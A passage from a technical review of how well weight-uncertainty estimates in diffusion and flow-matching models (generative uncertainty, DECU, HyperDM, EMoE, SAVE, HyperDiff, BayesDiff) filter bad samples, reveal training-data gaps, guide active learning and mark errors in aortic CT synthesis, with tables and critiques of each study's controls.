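| De Vita and Belagiannis | 9.20 | 61.80 | 73.46 | 11.39 | 58.82 | 70.70 |
| Generative uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.14 | 71.92 | 10.14 | 61.26 | 69.60 |
| Realism score | 8.24 | 70.29 | 69.12 | 9.76 | 67.95 | 66.32 |
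| Rarity score | 8.37 | 67.21 | 67.76 | 10.09 | 64.99 | 67.73 |

On U-ViT, generative uncertainty lowered FID by 1.57, about five times as much as BayesDiff. In this comparison, BayesDiff lowered FID by 0.30 on U-ViT and 0.11 on ADM, less than the 0.43 and 0.20 that Kou and colleagues reported after discarding the same share of images, a sixth. The method of De Vita and Belagiannis helped on U-ViT but not on ADM. Jazbec and colleagues had to reimplement it because they could not get the original code to run.

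Precision gives a rough idea of how many unrealistic images each filter discarded. On U-ViT, about 39 per cent of the generated images lie outside the region that real images occupy in feature space, so discarding 2,000 at random would remove about 780 of them. The figures in the table imply that BayesDiff removed about 860, generative uncertainty about 1,100 and the realism score about 1,720. By this measure, about 900 of the images that generative uncertainty rejected were acceptable.

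The realism and rarity scores do not use uncertainty. Both compare a generated image with 50,000 training images, using features from the Inception network. Realism is high when the image lies close to real ones, and rarity is high when it is unusual compared with them. Both scores lead in precision partly because precision also measures whether an image lies close to real ones. Generative uncertainty had a better FID than these scores on U-ViT but a worse one on ADM, and it kept more variety than either score on both models.

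Generative uncertainty seems to catch different faults from realism and rarity. On U-ViT, realism and rarity had a rank correlation of −0.85, so they carry much the same information. Generative uncertainty had a correlation of only −0.27 with realism and 0.38 with rarity. When Jazbec and colleagues filtered images by the sum of their ranks under two scores, generative uncertainty gave an FID of 7.60 with realism and 7.56 with rarity, while realism and rarity together gave 8.26. Someone who has the training images would therefore probably benefit from combining generative uncertainty with one of the other two scores.

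Selecting images by the model's own likelihood instead did not work. The 10,000 ADM images with the highest likelihood had an FID of 11.86, worse than a random selection. High-likelihood images tended to be simple pictures on clean backgrounds, whatever their quality.

The method also works for flow matching without modification, because it only needs a way to turn noise and weights into an image. On a flow-matching model, filtering lowered FID from 11.80 to 10.48 and raised precision from 61.04 to 64.71 per cent. Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman later retested it on other flow-matching models. On ImageNet, it lowered FID more than the default form of their own learned variance did, while BayesDiff gave no consistent improvement.

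### One extra image at half the steps

Generating five extra images with 50 steps each takes 250 runs of the denoiser, on top of the 50 for the original. On three datasets, Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman found that sampling with generative uncertainty took about six to seven times as much total computation as sampling alone. BayesDiff took a little over twice as much. The sets of weights differ only in the last layer, but they can't share most of the denoiser's work because, after the first step, each set has produced a different noisy image that all the layers must process.

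On ADM, Jazbec and colleagues got about 80 per cent of the improvement with a tenth of the extra computation by generating a single extra image with 25 steps. FID was 10.36, compared with 10.14 in the full setting and 11.31 for a random selection. The user's own image still gets all 50 steps, so its quality does not suffer.

With one extra image, the score measures how far apart two images are in CLIP features. In the lower-compute setting, the two images also differ in their number of steps, so part of the distance is unrelated to the weights. One control is to make the second image with 25 steps and the trained weights. If filtering by that distance worked equally well, the Laplace approximation would be unnecessary here, and the method would be testing whether an image stays similar when the sampler takes fewer steps.

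### What the encoder adds and what the posterior adds

The pixel experiment still uses several sets of weights but changes how the images are compared. Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman did roughly the opposite, comparing CLIP features without a weight posterior. They used the variances their network had learned in training to draw several versions of each finished image, then measured how much the features varied. Filtering by this score gave a lower FID than filtering by generative uncertainty on both versions of ImageNet, but a higher one on CIFAR-10. It took 3.5 to 4.4 times less computation.

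They also checked how well each score tracked an image's distance from real images. The rank correlations were close on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Generative uncertainty | Learned variance with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | 0.42 | 0.44 |

A Laplace approximation is therefore not the only source of variation that works with an encoder. But the learned variances also contain information from the training data, so this doesn't show that any random disturbance would work.

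The posterior may capture little of the uncertainty that the data leave. Only about 14,000 of ADM's roughly 421 million weights vary, and about 18,000 of U-ViT's 500 million. The approximation treats these weights as independent, and Jazbec and colleagues estimated its curvature from 1 or 2 per cent of the training images. Gupta and colleagues object that last-layer methods ignore uncertainty in the earlier layers, and this objection partly applies here. Full runs include the earlier layers' sensitivity to their input, because those layers respond at the next step when the last layer changes the noisy image, but the runs leave out uncertainty about the earlier layers' own weights.

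The decisive test would keep the full runs and the CLIP comparison but replace the Laplace covariance with equal variances for all last-layer weights. Another version would keep the trained weights fixed and slightly perturb the starting noise. Kou and colleagues found that starting noise with a high BayesDiff score gives noticeably different faces after a small perturbation. If either version filtered as well as the original, the method could still be a good filter, but it would be measuring how stable an image is rather than the uncertainty left by the training data. The encoder's contribution is fairly clear, but the posterior has not yet been shown to be more than a convenient way to perturb the network.

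### Does the filter just remove difficult classes?

Some ImageNet classes are harder to generate than others. A filter could improve FID and precision by discarding most images of the hard classes, without separating good images from bad ones within a class. Such a filter would not help someone who asks for a black swan and wants the best of several images.

Jazbec and colleagues averaged their score over the images of each class and found that the averages differ considerably. They conclude that the filter shifts the mix of classes and attribute the loss of recall to this shift. But with about 12 images per class, some of the spread is due to chance. Even if all classes were equally hard, the standard deviation of the class averages would be about 29 per cent of the standard deviation of the individual scores.

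The filter probably does not remove whole classes. It discards a sixth of the images, and recall on U-ViT fell by 1.9 percentage points. If the discarded images had been all the images from a sixth of the classes, recall could have fallen by as much as 12 points, unless images of similar classes made up for the missing ones. The paper also ranks 128 images within each of two classes, black swan and Tibetan terrier, and in both the low-scoring images look better than the high-scoring ones.

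Inspecting two classes by eye gives only weak evidence, and the filter could still be discarding more images from the hard classes. An easy test would be to discard the same share of images from every class. Any remaining improvement in FID would have to come from choosing between images of the same class.

### Molecules

CLIP does not work on molecules, and Jazbec and colleagues list their method's dependence on an image encoder as a limitation. Seij and colleagues, including Jazbec, avoid both the encoder and the extra runs with a molecular score computed only along the trained network's sampling path. The score averages the variance of the predicted noise over the last steps, the atoms and the values that describe each atom, including its position. It therefore measures how much the networks differ on the next small correction, not whether the alternative networks would have produced a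 different molecule.

The score was related to quality for both models that Seij and colleagues tested on QM9, the collection of small molecules. The table gives rank correlations over 10,000 generated molecules, where a negative value means that molecules with higher scores tend to be worse.

| Quality measure | EDM: uncertainty | EDM: likelihood | GeoLDM: uncertainty | GeoLDM: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
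| Whole molecule stable | −0.284 | −0.150 | −0.333 | −0.171 |
| Atoms stable | −0.305 | −0.160 | −0.334 | −0.178 |
| Chemically valid | −0.212 | −0.100 | −0.266 | −0.147 |

These correlations are modest but in every case stronger than those of the likelihood score. Discarding half of EDM's molecules raised the share of stable molecules by about 10 per cent, the share of valid ones by about 5 per cent and the share of stable atoms by about 1 per cent. Seij and colleagues point out that switching from EDM to the newer GeoLDM gives about the same improvement.

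The reported gain implies that nearly three quarters of the rejected half were stable, since about 82 per cent of all EDM's molecules are. Even among the real molecules in QM9, only 95.2 per cent count as stable. Discarding stable molecules is worthwhile when a laboratory test costs far more than generating another molecule. The correction in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* changes the sampler instead, so it keeps every molecule.

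Filtering did not help on GEOM-Drugs, the collection of larger molecules. Whole-molecule stability was unlikely to show a benefit, because almost no molecules are stable for any of the models the paper compares. But the shares of stable atoms and valid molecules did not improve meaningfully either, and Seij and colleagues leave the reason open.

Their work includes the control that is missing for images, and equal variances for all the uncertain weights did almost as well as the Laplace covariance. If the uncertain weights belong to a single linear last layer, there is a simple formula for what remains. An output $w^\top h$ whose weights all have variance $1/\lambda$ has variance

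$$\frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{\lambda}$$

where $h$ is the list of features that the earlier layers compute. The score is then just the squared length of that list, and one could compute it in an ordinary run without drawing any weights. Seij and colleagues treat more than one layer as uncertain, so the formula need not hold exactly for their models, but the length of $h$ would be a cheap baseline to compare with. They also suggest measuring the disagreement in the features of a pretrained molecular encoder, as Jazbec and colleagues did with CLIP for images.

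## Can the estimates reveal gaps in the training data?

Epistemic uncertainty should be high where training data are scarce and should fall as more data arrive. Most tests so far have instead checked whether high-scoring samples tend to be faulty. A score can pass those tests just by responding to how unstable a sample is, as the molecular score of Seij and colleagues seems to do. A more direct test is to vary the amount of training data and see whether the estimate changes accordingly. Two papers from 2024 introduced the test designs that later work builds on.

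### One image per class, or 1,300

Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, built an ensemble called DECU (Diffusion Ensembles for Capturing Uncertainty). They started from a published model of 456 million weights that generates ImageNet pictures by class, and kept all of its weights except those in the label embedding, which they restarted from random values. This layer turns a class such as "bullfrog" into a list of numbers for the denoiser, and has 512 weights for each of the 1,000 classes, or 512,000 in total. DECU's five members differ only in this layer.

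Each member was trained on one image per class for 100 of the classes, ten per class for another 100, 100 per class for a third group of 100, and all the available images, up to 1,300 per class, for the remaining 700. Each member drew its own images at random, so for a class with one image the five members usually learned from five different photographs.

DECU measures disagreement by the mutual information between output and weights, which is how much the output would tell us about which member produced it. At each denoising step, every member gives a normal distribution for the next noisy sample. The mutual information has no simple formula, so Berry and colleagues estimate it from the distance $D_{ij}$ between the distributions of each pair of members:

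$$\hat I = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-D_{ij}}\Big)$$

The estimate is 0 when all members agree and approaches $\ln M$, about 1.61 for five members, when they are all far apart.

DDIM injects no noise, so each distribution shrinks to a single point and the usual distances between normal distributions are undefined. Berry and colleagues use the squared distance between the points instead. When five members give five different points, the output identifies the member that made it, so the true mutual information is $\ln 5$ however close together the points are. Under DDIM, the DECU score therefore measures the spread of the points, up to a ceiling, rather than mutual information. When the members disagree only slightly, the score is about twice the weight variance, summed over all the values of the sample.

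One randomly chosen member runs the chain from pure noise down to a branching step, and from there all five members continue separately. The score approaches its ceiling for every class as the members move further from the branch, so Berry and colleagues measure it immediately after branching. In the main test they branched at step 5 of 1,000, the last of their 200 DDIM steps, and averaged over eight noise draws per class. The score therefore compares the five members' versions of the last small correction to an almost finished sample.

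Classes with more training images tended to have lower scores, and the average fell from group to group. Berry and colleagues also compared finished images from different members by structural similarity, for which 1 means identical:

| Branching step | 1 image per class | 10 images | 100 images | 1,300 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (pure noise) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 750 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
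| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 250 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The members agreed most on the classes with all their images, but they agreed about as much on classes with one image as on classes with ten.

The design also confounds a shortage of images with a shortage of training. If every image came up equally often, each member trained on the picture in a single-image class about 30 times and on pictures from a full class about 40,000 times. The 512 numbers for a rare class began at different random values in each member and had little chance to change. The members may therefore have disagreed because their training on that class was unfinished. Training on the rare images more often would separate the two explanations.

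### Many weights, many samples

Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024), in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, took on reconstruction and forecasting, where there is one true answer. Their method, HyperDM, trains a hypernetwork that turns eight random numbers into a full set of weights for the denoiser. (A comparison of CT methods from October 2026, which the next section describes, calls it HyperDiff.) For a given input, such as a poor-quality scan, HyperDM draws $M$ sets of weights and generates $N$ samples with each. If $x_{ij}$ is the value of one pixel in sample $j$ from weights $i$, the two estimates are

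$$\widehat{\mathrm{EU}} = \mathrm{Var}_i\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_{ij}\Big), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{AU}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_j(x_{ij})$$

The variance of the $M$ means estimates epistemic uncertainty, and the mean of the $M$ variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty. These are the two terms of the law of total variance, and both describe the input rather than any single sample.

Each of the $M$ means comes from only $N$ samples, so it contains some sampling noise. Even if all the sets of weights were identical, their means would differ by chance, with a variance of about $\mathrm{AU}/N$. On average, then,

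$$\widehat{\mathrm{EU}} \approx \mathrm{EU} + \frac{\mathrm{AU}}{N}$$

In the earlier example with normally distributed data and 100 observations, the true values are 0.010 for the epistemic term and about 1 for the aleatoric term. With $N = 10$, the epistemic estimate would average 0.11, which is eleven times the true value. With $N = 100$ it would still average twice the true value, and it would take $N = 10{,}000$ to reduce the excess to 1 per cent of the true value. A larger $M$ doesn't help, because it only reduces how much the estimate varies around the same wrong average.

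Subtracting $\widehat{\mathrm{AU}}/N$ removes the bias, but the result can be negative. With a deterministic sampler, one could also reuse the same $N$ noise draws for every set of weights. The chance errors in the means would then be almost the same in every row and mostly cancel. In the normal example, this would cut the bias from $1/N$ to about $0.005/N$.

### Growing the training set

Chan and colleagues tested the epistemic estimate on points scattered around a sine curve, with a noise variance of 0.01. They trained HyperDM on four datasets of different sizes, then drew 10 sets of weights and 10,000 samples from each. For comparison, the last column gives the variance that would remain after estimating a single constant from the same number of equally noisy observations.

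| Training examples | HyperDM's epistemic estimate (millionths) | Variance of a learned constant (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 192 | 100 |
| 200 | 22.0 | 50 |
| 400 | 11.7 | 25 |
| 800 | 1.83 | 12.5 |

The estimate falls at every step, as it should. But the leak alone is about $0.01/10{,}000$, or one millionth, which is more than half of the smallest estimate. The estimates also look too small. A whole curve is harder to learn than a constant, yet from 200 examples onwards HyperDM's estimates are lower than the uncertainty would be in learning a constant. These results are consistent with the earlier concern that a hypernetwork can learn to ignore its random input.

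As in the DECU experiment, more data also meant more training. Chan and colleagues made 500 passes through each dataset, or about 2,000 weight updates for the smallest and 12,500 for the largest. With 100 examples, the model had not learned the curve and predicted worse than a Bayesian neural network, a baseline that learns a distribution for every weight. The estimate therefore fell most steeply, between 100 and 200 examples, as the model began to fit the data. The baseline's estimate also fell, from 0.091 to 0.012.

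The aleatoric estimate did better. For true noise variances of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, HyperDM gave 0.02, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.64.

### Metal implants and a hot spot

For real images, Chan and colleagues kept the training sets fixed at about 1,000 lung CT scans and about 1,000 maps of surface temperature. They then altered an input so that it contained something the training data lacked. The CT task was to reconstruct a scan from 45 X-ray views, and the weather task was to predict temperatures six hours ahead. They compared HyperDM with dropout and with an ensemble of ten separately trained diffusion models, and measured accuracy by the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the average prediction (higher is better).

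| Method | Training time, CT | Accuracy, CT | Accuracy, weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 47 minutes | 30.25 dB | 31.34 dB |
| Ensemble of ten | 441 minutes | 34.95 dB | 32.83 dB |
| HyperDM | 49 minutes | 35.16 dB | 33.15 dB |

HyperDM matched the ensemble's accuracy in about a ninth of the training time. When Chan and colleagues inserted metal implants along the spine in a scan, the epistemic maps of HyperDM and the ensemble both highlighted the metal, but the dropout map did not. When they added a hot spot over north-eastern Canada to a temperature map, HyperDM isolated it most clearly, while dropout marked parts of the central United States instead. With four or fewer sets of weights, HyperDM's map understated the uncertainty around the hot spot and overstated it elsewhere.

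These are single images judged by eye, and both alterations are extreme. A simple check of whether the input values were usual for that place might also have found them. The maps used only 100 samples per set of weights, so each epistemic map contains about 1 per cent of the aleatoric one.

### Prompts in Finnish

Outsiders often cannot count the training images behind a commercial or public image generator. Berry, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *EMoE*, used language to look for gaps instead. They took an existing network that combines four publicly available image models as "experts", ran each expert's path from the same starting noise, and measured the variance of the internal features after the first denoising step. The method needs no training and gives a score before the image is generated.

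One experiment used 10,000 English captions and their Finnish translations. The Finnish prompts were expected to give higher uncertainty because Finnish is rarer in large collections of captioned images. The uncertainty estimates distinguished Finnish prompts from English ones with an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.571 for DECU. Images generated from the Finnish prompts also matched their captions far less well. Across 25 languages, the correlation between average uncertainty and average match was −0.79. Finnish prompts containing "pizza", a word the two languages share, often had low uncertainty and produced suitable images.

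The training data are unknown, so their coverage of each language is a guess. Different people tuned the four models for different purposes, so the models may disagree for reasons unrelated to missing data. Among ordinary English prompts, the uncertainty score only slightly separated good images from bad. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption, fell from 31.58 in the least uncertain quarter of prompts to 31.22 in the most uncertain.

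### Where to measure a radio signal

If an estimate finds gaps in the training data, filling them should improve a model faster than adding data at random. Choosing new data this way is called active learning. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) suggests how much a perfect estimate could help. It used an image-classification task for which the exact epistemic uncertainty was known. Choosing images by their epistemic uncertainty raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing them by total uncertainty, which also favours images that are ambiguous regardless of what the model has learned.

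*Active Learning for Channel Knowledge Map Construction via Bayesian Inference Diffusion Models*, a June 2026 study of radio maps, chose half of its measurement points mainly by their last-layer Laplace variance. The table compares this with placing all the measurements at random. The numbers are normalised squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

| Measurements | Random, empty streets | Guided, empty streets | Random, with vehicles | Guided, with vehicles |
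|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.57 | 5.06 | 6.44 | 6.01 |
| 1,000 | 4.95 | 4.30 | 5.28 | 4.66 |
| 1,500 | 4.09 | 3.59 | 5.06 | 4.50 |
| 2,000 | 3.97 | 3.43 | 4.83 | 4.24 |

Guided placement won at every budget. On the maps with vehicles, 1,000 guided measurements gave a smaller error than 2,000 random ones.

Random placement is a weak baseline here, though. The signal inside buildings is always zero in these maps, so measurements there are wasted, and the guided method placed almost none there. The model's input includes a plan of the buildings, so anyone could avoid them without an uncertainty estimate. The study doesn't compare the guided method with evenly spaced outdoor points, the obvious simple rule.

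The estimate also does not match the task. New measurements add information about one city map but do not change the model's weights. They mainly reduce noise variance, which here is the variety of maps that one model can produce given the measurements so far. *Diffusion Active Learning* (2025) uses noise variance for CT. It draws several reconstructions from a single model and takes the next measurement where they differ. The researchers tried several rules for choosing that measurement and found no significant difference between them. Running the radio experiment with noise variance in place of weight variance would show whether the Laplace approximation contributes anything.

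### Which demonstrations a robot needs

In 2024, Berry and colleagues considered active learning infeasible for large diffusion models because every new batch of data would require another round of training. Researchers in robot learning have since made it practical with smaller rounds of fine-tuning. Their models are policies, networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Many generate the movements by flow matching. The policies learn from demonstrations, which are slow to collect, so it matters which ones researchers ask for.

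Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned the same pretrained policy twice on differently shuffled data and compared the two results. For a given scene, they measured

$$\int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v^{(1)}_s(x_s) - v^{(2)}_s(x_s)\big\rVert^2\,ds$$

where $v^{(1)}$ and $v^{(2)}$ are the velocities that the two networks predict, and $s$ runs from pure noise at 0 to a finished movement at 1. They proved that for exact velocities this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Unlike the DECU score, it has no ceiling.

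Their procedure, SAVE, averages the score over many starting scenes for each task and picks tasks at random, favouring the more uncertain ones. Within each chosen task, it selects the most uncertain scene for a new demonstration. It then fine-tunes both policies on a mixture of old and new data and repeats the process. On three tasks with a real robot, 150 demonstrations chosen this way gave an average success rate of 47 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the best alternative. The alternatives included random choice and choosing the most visually varied scenes.

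In simulation, most of the benefit came from choosing the right tasks. SAVE's final success rate was 11.1 percentage points higher than with tasks picked uniformly, but only 3.4 points higher than with random scenes from the same chosen tasks. Römer and colleagues had also tuned how strongly SAVE favours uncertain tasks, a setting that random choice doesn't have.

They also adapted DECU as a baseline. For one policy, X-VLA, their own score had a rank correlation of 0.53 with a task's failure rate, compared with 0.48 for the generative uncertainty of Jazbec and colleagues and 0.06 for DECU. In tests by Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues, the DECU score was at its maximum and barely changed when instructions became vaguer. Most of the other scores didn't respond either when they used the ordinary last layer, but they rose once the researchers gave that layer extra features describing the images and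 the instruction. The last layer had apparently lost information that would have revealed a gap.

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also chose demonstrations with CoMP, their method for carrying weight uncertainty through the sampler. The version of CoMP that runs the network at several points around the current state improved the success rate over random choice by an average of 3.5 percentage points across sets of 25 to 250 demonstrations. The version based on derivatives alone helped little.

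BayesDiff's result depended on the number of sampling steps. With 10 steps, its choices beat random ones by 2.7 points, but with 50 steps they were 2.9 points worse than random. CoMP's advantage stayed between 3.3 and 3.7 points. BayesDiff's variance shrinks as the steps get finer. That would be harmless here if the ranking by uncertainty stayed the same, but on a related set of robot tasks the ranking changed too. BayesDiff correctly identified at most 40 per cent of the most and least uncertain scenes, compared with 77 to 93 per cent for CoMP.

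Other robot systems use disagreement to decide when a person should step in. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) trains several diffusion policies on the same data and treats high variance between their movements as a sign of an unfamiliar situation. *VR-DAgger* (2026) runs one policy ten times with dropout on, finds the most uncertain stretch of a failed attempt, and asks a person to correct only that part. If each run also starts from new noise, the variance between runs will include the ordinary variety among good movements.

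### Measuring coverage without varying the weights

All these robot scores except the dropout one need a second network or a distribution over weights. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, asked whether that is necessary. They took the internal features $z$ that a single policy computes for a scene and compared them with the features $Z$ of its training scenes:

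$$u(z) = k(z,z) - k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

Here $k$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, $K$ holds the similarities among the training scenes, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With a single training scene, the uncertainty is about 0.19 at similarity 0.9 and about 0.75 at similarity 0.5. After adding a demonstration, one can recompute the uncertainty without retraining, and it will be lower for similar scenes.

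If $k$ is the ordinary dot product of the features, $u$ is $\lambda$ times the last-layer Laplace variance given in an earlier section. We can therefore also read that variance as a measure of how well the training data cover an input in feature space.

In the SAVE procedure, choosing demonstrations by this score worked about as well as using the two-policy ensemble, and the score was up to 50 times faster to compute. Römer and colleagues had earlier used their score to detect failures on a real robot, with a similar result. Adding random noise to one policy's weights gave a balanced accuracy of 68 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for two trained policies at the same number of evaluations.

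Keller and colleagues also examined the standard simulated test. It mixes tasks that are well covered in the policy's training data with tasks that are barely covered, so a score does well if it identifies the tasks that lack demonstrations. Within a task, chance differences between attempts hide most of the real differences between scenes. They therefore made controlled changes to the camera view, the instruction or the robot's state. Separate scores for each kind of input could then identify which one was unfamiliar, and scores for the whole input could also detect new combinations of familiar parts.

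## Do uncertainty maps mark the pixels that are wrong?

A map of pixel variances helps a doctor only if the variance is high where the image is wrong. Testing this requires a task with one true answer and a definition of "wrong" that ignores harmless differences in brightness. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) uses such a task, based on CT scans of the aorta, the body's main artery. It compares six methods, including BayesDiff and HyperDM (called HyperDiff in the paper).

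### Judging an image by its anatomy

Doctors usually examine a bulging aorta after injecting a contrast agent that makes the blood bright on the scan. Some patients are allergic to the agent, and doctors may withhold it from people with poor kidney function. A model that turns an ordinary CT scan into a contrast-enhanced one could spare them the injection. But *AortaDiff* (Ou, Bi and colleagues, 2025) explains that clot and flowing blood look almost the same on an ordinary scan, so the model has to draw a boundary that is barely visible in its input.

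The later study tests that model, which generates a contrast-enhanced slice together with an outline of the open channel that blood flows through. A pixel is wrong if it lies inside the model's outline or the reference outline but not both. For a whole slice, the study uses the Dice score, which is twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Identical outlines score 1, and the model averaged 0.90.

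The main test set has 1,316 slices from 20 Oxford patients, with outlines drawn by experts. An external set has 5,950 slices from 61 patients in five countries. For the external set, a neural network drew the reference outlines on the real contrast-enhanced scans, and people reviewed the outlines.

The uncertainty comes from the generated image, but the errors come from the model's outline of the channel, so the outline has to match the image. Three separately trained networks outlined the channel in the generated images and agreed with the model's outline at an average Dice of 0.95, which Ou and colleagues take as confirmation of the match. But the 0.05 shortfall from perfect agreement is half as large as the model's shortfall from the true outline, so some pixels counted as wrong may be right in the generated image. Poor alignment between a patient's two scans seems to matter less, since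 the pixel results differed by at most 0.03 between well-aligned and less well-aligned slices.

### Pixels and regions

All six methods used DDIM with 10 steps. Five ran the sampler 400 times per slice, which took 42 to 55 seconds, while BayesDiff ran it once. The pixel AUROC measures how well the variance separates wrong pixels inside the aorta from correct ones. The regional test divides the aorta into small patches and correlates each patch's average variance with its share of wrong pixels.

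| Method | What varies | Runs | Pixel AUROC | Regional rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Units switched off and noise, 20 × 20 | 400 | 0.830 | 0.65 |
| HyperDiff | Generated weights and noise, 20 × 20 | 400 | 0.815 | 0.64 |
| Repeated sampling | Starting noise | 400 | 0.809 | 0.60 |
| Input augmentation | Rotation, scale and cropping of the input | 400 | 0.787 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble | Four trained models and noise, 4 × 100 | 400 | 0.689 | 0.44 |
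| BayesDiff | Last-layer weights | 1 | 0.493 | −0.24 |

BayesDiff did no better than chance at identifying wrong pixels, and the patches it marked as most uncertain tended to contain fewer errors. The order of the top three methods is less certain than it appears in the table, because the AUROC varied between slices with a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.09 and the slices come from only 20 patients. If slices from the same patient have similar AUROCs, each average has a standard error of about 0.02, which is as large as the gap between dropout and repeated sampling.

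Another test removed the most uncertain pixels first and recalculated the Dice score on the rest. HyperDiff dropped to fourth place because it gave some wrong pixels a very low variance. Their neighbours usually had a high variance, so averaging over patches hid the problem and HyperDiff tied with dropout. The removal test treats false alarms unevenly, because removing a correct pixel lowers the Dice score if the pixel is inside the channel but leaves it unchanged if the pixel is in the clot.

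### Failed images, other hospitals and stents

For whole images, the researchers reduced each map to one number, such as its mean or maximum, and checked whether it was higher for failed images. When failure meant a Dice score below 0.65, dropout, augmentation, repeated sampling and the ensemble all had an AUROC above 0.9. Their AUROCs stayed above 0.8 as the cutoff for failure rose to about 0.85, then fell. The uncertainty scores did little to distinguish among images that were segmented well. Even with HyperDiff, which ranked the images best, discarding the most uncertain 95 per cent of images raised the average Dice score only to about 0.93.

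On the external scans, dropout was the most consistent method, with an AUROC above 0.8 for nearly every definition of failure and most ways of summarising the map. Repeated sampling, augmentation and HyperDiff came next, and BayesDiff was again much weaker. This part of the study covers only whole images, so it doesn't show whether the maps still marked the pixels that were wrong.

None of the training scans contained a stent, a metal tube that supports an artery from inside, but 1,575 of the external slices did. Five methods separated these slices from the others with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85. BayesDiff scored 0.48 with the mean of its map but 0.82 with the maximum, so its variance may rise sharply in a few pixels and hardly at all elsewhere.

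Repeated sampling with one fixed set of weights scored 0.79 to 0.85 and HyperDiff scored 0.75 to 0.81, even though epistemic uncertainty should have an advantage in this test because the training data contained no stents. The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, the brightest pixel inside the aorta. Metal is bright on an ordinary CT scan, so that pixel might reveal a stent without any diffusion model. The one outside method in the study, which compares an image's features with those of its nearest neighbours, scored 0.43 to 0.44, worse than guessing. All the stent slices come from 18 patients, so the scores may partly reflect other peculiarities of those patients.

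### Most of the maps show total variance

Every method in the study except HyperDiff and BayesDiff uses the plain variance of all 400 samples. This is noise variance for repeated sampling, but predictive variance for dropout and the ensemble. The study therefore doesn't show how well disagreement between the four trained models alone would have marked the errors.

Varying the noise alone gave a pixel AUROC of 0.809, and also switching off units at random raised it only to 0.830. This suggests that the map's ability to pick out wrong pixels came mostly from the noise, which fits the earlier argument that, where there is one true answer, the variance due to noise predicts error if the model's probabilities are right.

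The ensemble's result is more puzzling. If its four models had agreed, its map would have looked like that of repeated sampling and should have scored about the same. The models may have differed slightly in how bright they made the blood, which would add variance throughout the channel, including at pixels whose anatomy is correct. Another possible explanation is that the ensemble was scored on a different set of errors, because each method was judged on the errors in its own output. The researchers could check the first explanation without new runs by calculating the variance between the four models' average images.

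*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about ensembles. It tested 19 combinations of methods, some with diffusion models, on three sets of medical images that several experts had outlined. Ensembles did best at most tasks, including detecting unfamiliar images. This study separated disagreement between models from the rest of the uncertainty, whereas the CT study pooled the variance. That may explain the different results, but the tasks also differed.

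### Two maps that look the same

HyperDiff provides separate epistemic and aleatoric maps, but the separation made almost no practical difference in this experiment. Inside the aorta, the two maps had an average rank correlation of 0.962. They also performed about equally well at every level, so Ou and colleagues reported only the epistemic results.

Part of the overlap comes from the leak described in the previous section. With 20 samples per set of weights, the epistemic map contains one twentieth of the aleatoric variance, which could account for nearly all of the correlation. If the hypernetwork had produced identical weights all 20 times, with fresh noise for each set, the epistemic map would be the aleatoric map divided by 20, with a random error of about 32 per cent at each pixel. The two maps would still have a rank correlation of about 0.96 if about two thirds of the pixels have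 a variance within a factor of 3.5 of the typical value.

The same leakage occurs in climate research, where scientists compare several models and run each one a few times. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) subtracts it, which lowers the estimated disagreement between models but doesn't change the study's main conclusions. The correction matters most when the true disagreement is small. In the experiments of Christensen and colleagues, the average epistemic uncertainty was always less than a fifth of the aleatoric. If the epistemic variance in HyperDiff were 5 per cent of the aleatoric variance, half of the epistemic map would be leakage.

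A high correlation between the estimates doesn't prove that the separation failed. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the true uncertainties rise and fall together, accurate estimates must too. At the edge of a clot, for example, the scan is ambiguous, and the prediction may also depend most on the network's weights. But the true uncertainties may not be correlated strongly enough to explain the correlation between the estimates. On ImageNet, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi and colleagues, 2024) found that the two kinds of estimate were much more strongly correlated than the true quantities.

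A better test is to change one kind of uncertainty and check whether the estimate of the other stays the same. When de Jong and colleagues enlarged the training set of image classifiers, the aleatoric estimates usually rose, although the images were no more ambiguous. For the aorta, one could retrain HyperDiff on half the patients. The epistemic map should then get brighter and the aleatoric map should stay about the same.

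### Was the comparison fair to BayesDiff?

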